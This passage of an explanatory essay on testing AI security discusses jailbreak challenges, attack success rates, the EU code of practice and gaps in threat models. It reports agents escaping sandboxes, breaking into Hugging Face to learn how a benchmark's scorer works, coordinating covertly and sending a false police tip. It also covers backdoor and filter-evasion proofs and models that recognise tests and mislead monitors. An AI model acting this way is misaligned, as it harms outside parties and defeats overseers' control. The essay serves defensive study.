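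Participants submitted nine reports that answered more than six questions at the lower standard, and over 30 that answered the easiest question. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the best scores came from weaknesses in the automatic grader, which could give credit to long answers that weren't very useful. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count it because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the filters, but a real attacker would still have got the answers.

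The prototype was also too strict to release because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary requests on Claude's website. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In a test using automated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The 86% is a form of positive control because it shows that most of these attacks work when nothing blocks them.

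In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-question version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

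This doesn't contradict the earlier result or prove that the new version was weaker, because the systems, questions and participants all differed. Even if the prototype had been as easy to break, the first test might well have found nothing. One success among 339 people is a rate of about 0.3%, and at that rate there is a 58% chance that all 183 people would fail. Calculated by hours instead, a rate of one success in 3,700 hours gives a 28% chance of none in 4,720 hours. Both calculations are crude because skill and effort varied so much, but neither makes the clean result surprising.

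The public demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check their answers with an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out whether they were correct. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who kept triggering them.

### Attempt budgets in system cards

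A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has been through. Some of the 2026 cards report how an attacker's success changes with the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
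| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not quoted | 20.0% |

This comparison uses the same budget and benchmark for every model, so it meets several of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. It would still be unfair if the attacks suited some models better than others.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for an earlier model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate at 100 would have been 99%. More attempts don't always help much, however. AI4I (2026) tested Claude models against fixed and adaptive jailbreaks and found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two revisions or not at all.

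Results also depend on what the model is connected to. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. For the company with the email assistant, the most relevant result is the one from the set-up closest to its own, and a clean result for coding would provide very little evidence about its assistant.

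For jailbreaks, developers often report the total effort instead. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. The Constitutional Classifiers demonstration took about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. If Fable 5's safeguards were only as strong as those, 1,000 hours of work would still find no universal jailbreak about three-quarters of the time. Anthropic is suitably cautious in the card, where it describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

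After the release, a researcher claimed to have broken those safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's Kovacs, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, public information. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, and Anthropic was judging its own product. A definition of success published before the test would have made the dispute easier to settle.

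### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). The code is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it would cover the company that supplies the assistant's language model but not the company that uses the assistant.

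Under the requirements reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, red teaming is one of several acceptable ways to evaluate a model, but a developer must test its safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. The testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the model as it will be used, including with its tools, and do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

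Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or no qualified evaluator is available. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, developers must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires evaluations to be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test. Its glossary suggests ways to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated tests under different conditions, and a description of how the test differs from real use. These methods address many of the problems identified by Kaur and by Chouldechova and colleagues. But the code doesn't set a minimum number of attempts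 or a maximum attack success rate, or require a positive control. A developer could therefore report a clean result from a weak attacker, and the regulator would have to ask how often that attacker succeeds against a model known to be unsafe.

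## What the threat model leaves out

Even when an assistant withstands a strong attacker, the company may have tested it only against the threats that somebody thought to include. Estimates of unseen techniques don't help, because they describe new ways of carrying out a known threat. If the email assistant's threat model omits a threat, the assistant's owner probably won't run any test that could reveal it.

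### Five kinds of omission

The email assistant's threat model could have at least five kinds of gap:

| What is missing | Example | How the company might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An asset nobody listed | The accuracy of the assistant's answers. A stranger's email gives a false bank account number for a supplier, and the assistant repeats it when the employee asks where to send a payment. | Ask employees what they rely on the assistant for |
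| An actor nobody considered | The assistant itself. The mail system rejects a large attachment, so the assistant uploads the file to a public website and sends a link. | Ask what each component could do wrong with no attacker involved |
| An interface left off the diagram | The phone system turns voicemail into text and delivers it as internal mail, so a caller can dictate a prompt injection. | Compare the diagram with a log of everything that reaches the inbox |
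| A change after release | The provider switches to a model that can read text in pictures, so a logo in an email can now carry instructions. | Review the threat model at every update |
| An interaction between systems tested separately | The accounts system rejects invoices from strangers but accepts any that an employee forwards. The assistant forwards a stranger's invoice. | Test the two systems together |

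The easiest gaps to find are missing interfaces and changes made after the threat model was written, because an engineer can compare the threat model with code, logs and update notices. Assets and actors have no such record, so someone has to think of the missing ones.

Harmful interactions between systems are hard to find because there are so many combinations to test. A company with ten connected systems has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testing each system separately can miss these interactions. In the invoice example, the assistant passes its own test because no confidential file leaves the company, and the accounts system passes because it rejects requests from strangers.

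Copying a threat model from published research can carry over gaps in that research. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences focus on injection attacks. Benchmarks cover user requests and tool responses heavily but largely neglect messages between agents. The survey defines a threat model in the usual way, as a description of who the adversary is, what they want and what they have access to. That definition doesn't obviously cover an assistant that causes harm while trying to finish an ordinary task.

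### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 this neglected actor caused a serious incident. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and switched off some of the safeguards used in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service.

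According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Without being told to, they then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had intended every agent to work alone, but the three report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack.

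Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and they were trying to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

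### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI had identified part of the threat. According to its report, the controls on the test environment were meant to address uncontrolled outbound network activity, among other risks. But OpenAI wrongly assumed that agents without a direct internet connection were isolated, when the package service could fetch things from outside for them. METR adds that the service isn't designed to keep users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. OpenAI was therefore relying on one shared service to isolate the agents from both the internet and each other.

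The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, had also described this actor in public, telling a conference on 1 July that models might try to take control of the machine they run on in an "overzealous" attempt to help. His talk was about strengthening the sandbox's walls. Two agents later gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked one of them from the internet until it went through the package service.

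OpenAI had more specific warnings too. OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report cites people who say that the company had been told its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents had already done much of what they would do in July:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–12 May | During training, one agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Another left a note there for other agents. | None reported |
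| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue |
| 4–6 July | Agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the known flaws |
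| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July |

By late June, the threat was no longer hypothetical, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. So a company can leave a threat out of its threat model even when some of its employees have watched it happen.

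Training probably made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that one of the models had sometimes earned rewards for working around broken or missing tools, and that this kind of probing increased during a training run. The company had also trained the model to persist with long tasks.

### Claude on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

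In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of four incidents. In each, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, and Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. This setup would have been much safer if the environment had really been offline.

The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

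Anthropic says that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. Its earlier reports had described milder cases of models acting recklessly to finish a task. But Anthropic had never tested models in the situation where this tendency would do the most harm, an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

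Some of these tasks deliberately used live websites, so an accidental internet connection wasn't the issue. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited some harmful actions, such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

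The incidents don't show how often an office assistant would behave this way. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production instructions and software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure to under 1% of its previous level. But in one of the October cases, Mythos 5 was doing ordinary internal work when it got data from a state agency without paying the fee. The email assistant that uploads a file because the mail system rejected it would be doing much the same thing.

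### Three theoretical limits

A more careful team might have closed the gaps described so far. However, some theoretical results identify attacks that, under certain assumptions, a team can't eliminate by training, testing or filtering.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can reduce the bad part's share, α, without reaching zero. An attacker can then write a prompt made of sentences that the bad part would be more likely to produce. Each sentence shifts the model's continuation towards the bad part. If each one multiplies the odds of the bad part by e^β on average, the two parts become equally likely after about

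n = ln(1/α) / β

sentences. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 1, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The attacker needs about 14 sentences. If further training cuts α to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 28. Training has made the bad part a million times less likely, but the attack is only twice as long.

The proof shows that a prompt that elicits the behaviour exists if the model retains some probability of producing it and the model's two parts remain distinguishable from sentence to sentence. Real models may not divide this cleanly, and training might remove some behaviours completely. The proof also doesn't give an outsider a practical way to find the prompt, and it doesn't show that the prompt would get past a filter.

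The second result, from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's output. In one version, the model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding a trigger without the key is as hard as forging a signature, so no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads outputs will find one.

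A clean result from 300 emails, or 300 million, would therefore provide almost no evidence against such a backdoor in the email assistant. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor, not that any particular model has one. They also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can inspect the whole model, but they proved this only for certain simple kinds of model, not for large language models.

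Filters have a different weakness. Companies usually want a filter to be much faster than the model it protects, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit that difference. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. A sufficiently fast filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let some harmful prompts through or block harmless ones too. The paper also proves a related result for filters that check a model's answers.

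The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and shows that this happens for some models. It doesn't show that a given assistant can solve such puzzles, or that attackers would bother when easier methods work. It also doesn't rule out an effective filter that uses as much computation as the model. A fast filter can still stop most attacks, but a company can't assume that a better one will eventually catch them all.

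### Limiting the harm

Despite these results, the mail system can still block a confidential file from being sent to an outside address. That rule applies whatever the model outputs, so it works equally well against an injection, a backdoor or a puzzle. A threat model could then omit many attacks without leaving the file exposed.

The incidents partly support this reply. Anthropic believes that its September cases wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. It reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. But it did find that models had used mistakes in how people set up the sandboxes, so these limits protect the company only if engineers build them correctly.

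Useful systems also need some connection to the outside. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and they got out through the service that supplied them. Jason Keirstead, a security executive quoted by The Stack, argues that the agents didn't need direct access to that service because they could have asked a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location. That would have been slower, but it would have removed the route the agents used. The email assistant's owner faces the same choice between speed and security when an employee wants to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

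A second control helps only if it works when the first fails. Two controls that each fail 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if the same flaw defeats both. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, on the assumption that models may attack the controls themselves.

Even a perfect limit prevents only the harm it was designed for. The mail system's rule covers only files leaving the company, so it can't stop the assistant from giving the employee a false bank account number. So although good design greatly reduces the need to list attacks, somebody still has to list the assets, the openings and the actors who can use them.

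Limits can also weaken over time. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. It recommends having red-team agents continually try to break the most important security rules. For the email assistant, one such rule would be "no confidential file reaches an outside address". Testing a specific rule is more manageable for an automated attacker than finding everything that could go wrong, and the company could repeat the test after every change.

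### Learning from incidents

A company can also add threats to its threat model after incidents elsewhere. Before July 2026, few companies would have listed a group of AI agents sharing a server as a possible attacker. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points" for abstract threat models, because they let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

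If the company describes the new threat too narrowly, its fixes may leave other routes open. After the outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and removed the login that all the agents had shared. Within two days, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service and found a new way to leave messages in it. In attack-tree terms, OpenAI had blocked particular leaves but not the whole branch. A broader entry, such as "agents reach the internet through a service they share", would have given OpenAI a reason to remove the service, which it did only after the attack.

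Incidents can't improve a threat model until somebody notices them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incident as severe. The false police tip took more than two months to find. The owner of an email assistant would have far fewer records to search, but might not keep the ones they needed.

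Public reports also leave things out. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities. That is sensible, but other companies may learn the general type of failure without learning how to test for it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties, but others with similar systems won't necessarily be informed.

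METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't examine whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because the agreed scope excluded that question. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine both that question and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Without those answers, another developer can add the incident to its threat model but won't know which change would prevent a repeat.

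### Models that recognise a test

Turning an incident into a test helps only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

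It may also be a fair warning, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran that incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to think they came from a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave outside one.

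The greater danger for a company with a clean test result is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the email assistant recognises nine out of ten test emails and never leaks a file in response to those. After 300 clean emails, the rule of three appears to give an upper limit of 1% on the leak rate. But only 30 of the emails show how the assistant would behave in real use, so the limit should be 10%. If it recognises every test email, the result is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

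The company usually won't know how many tests the model recognised as tests, and reading the model's reasoning only partly answers the question. Before the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found situational awareness that was often unspoken, TechRadar reports. A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the earlier incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

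Some evidence does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. An engineer can check the mail system's rule by submitting a forbidden message directly, without using a language model. To check the model's behaviour, the company can compare test results with records of ordinary use. Suppose the assistant tries to get round a restriction in one of every 1,000 real tasks but in none of 10,000 similar test tasks. At the real rate, the tests should have produced about ten cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company should suspect that the model recognises the tests, or that the tests lack whatever prompts these attempts in real use.
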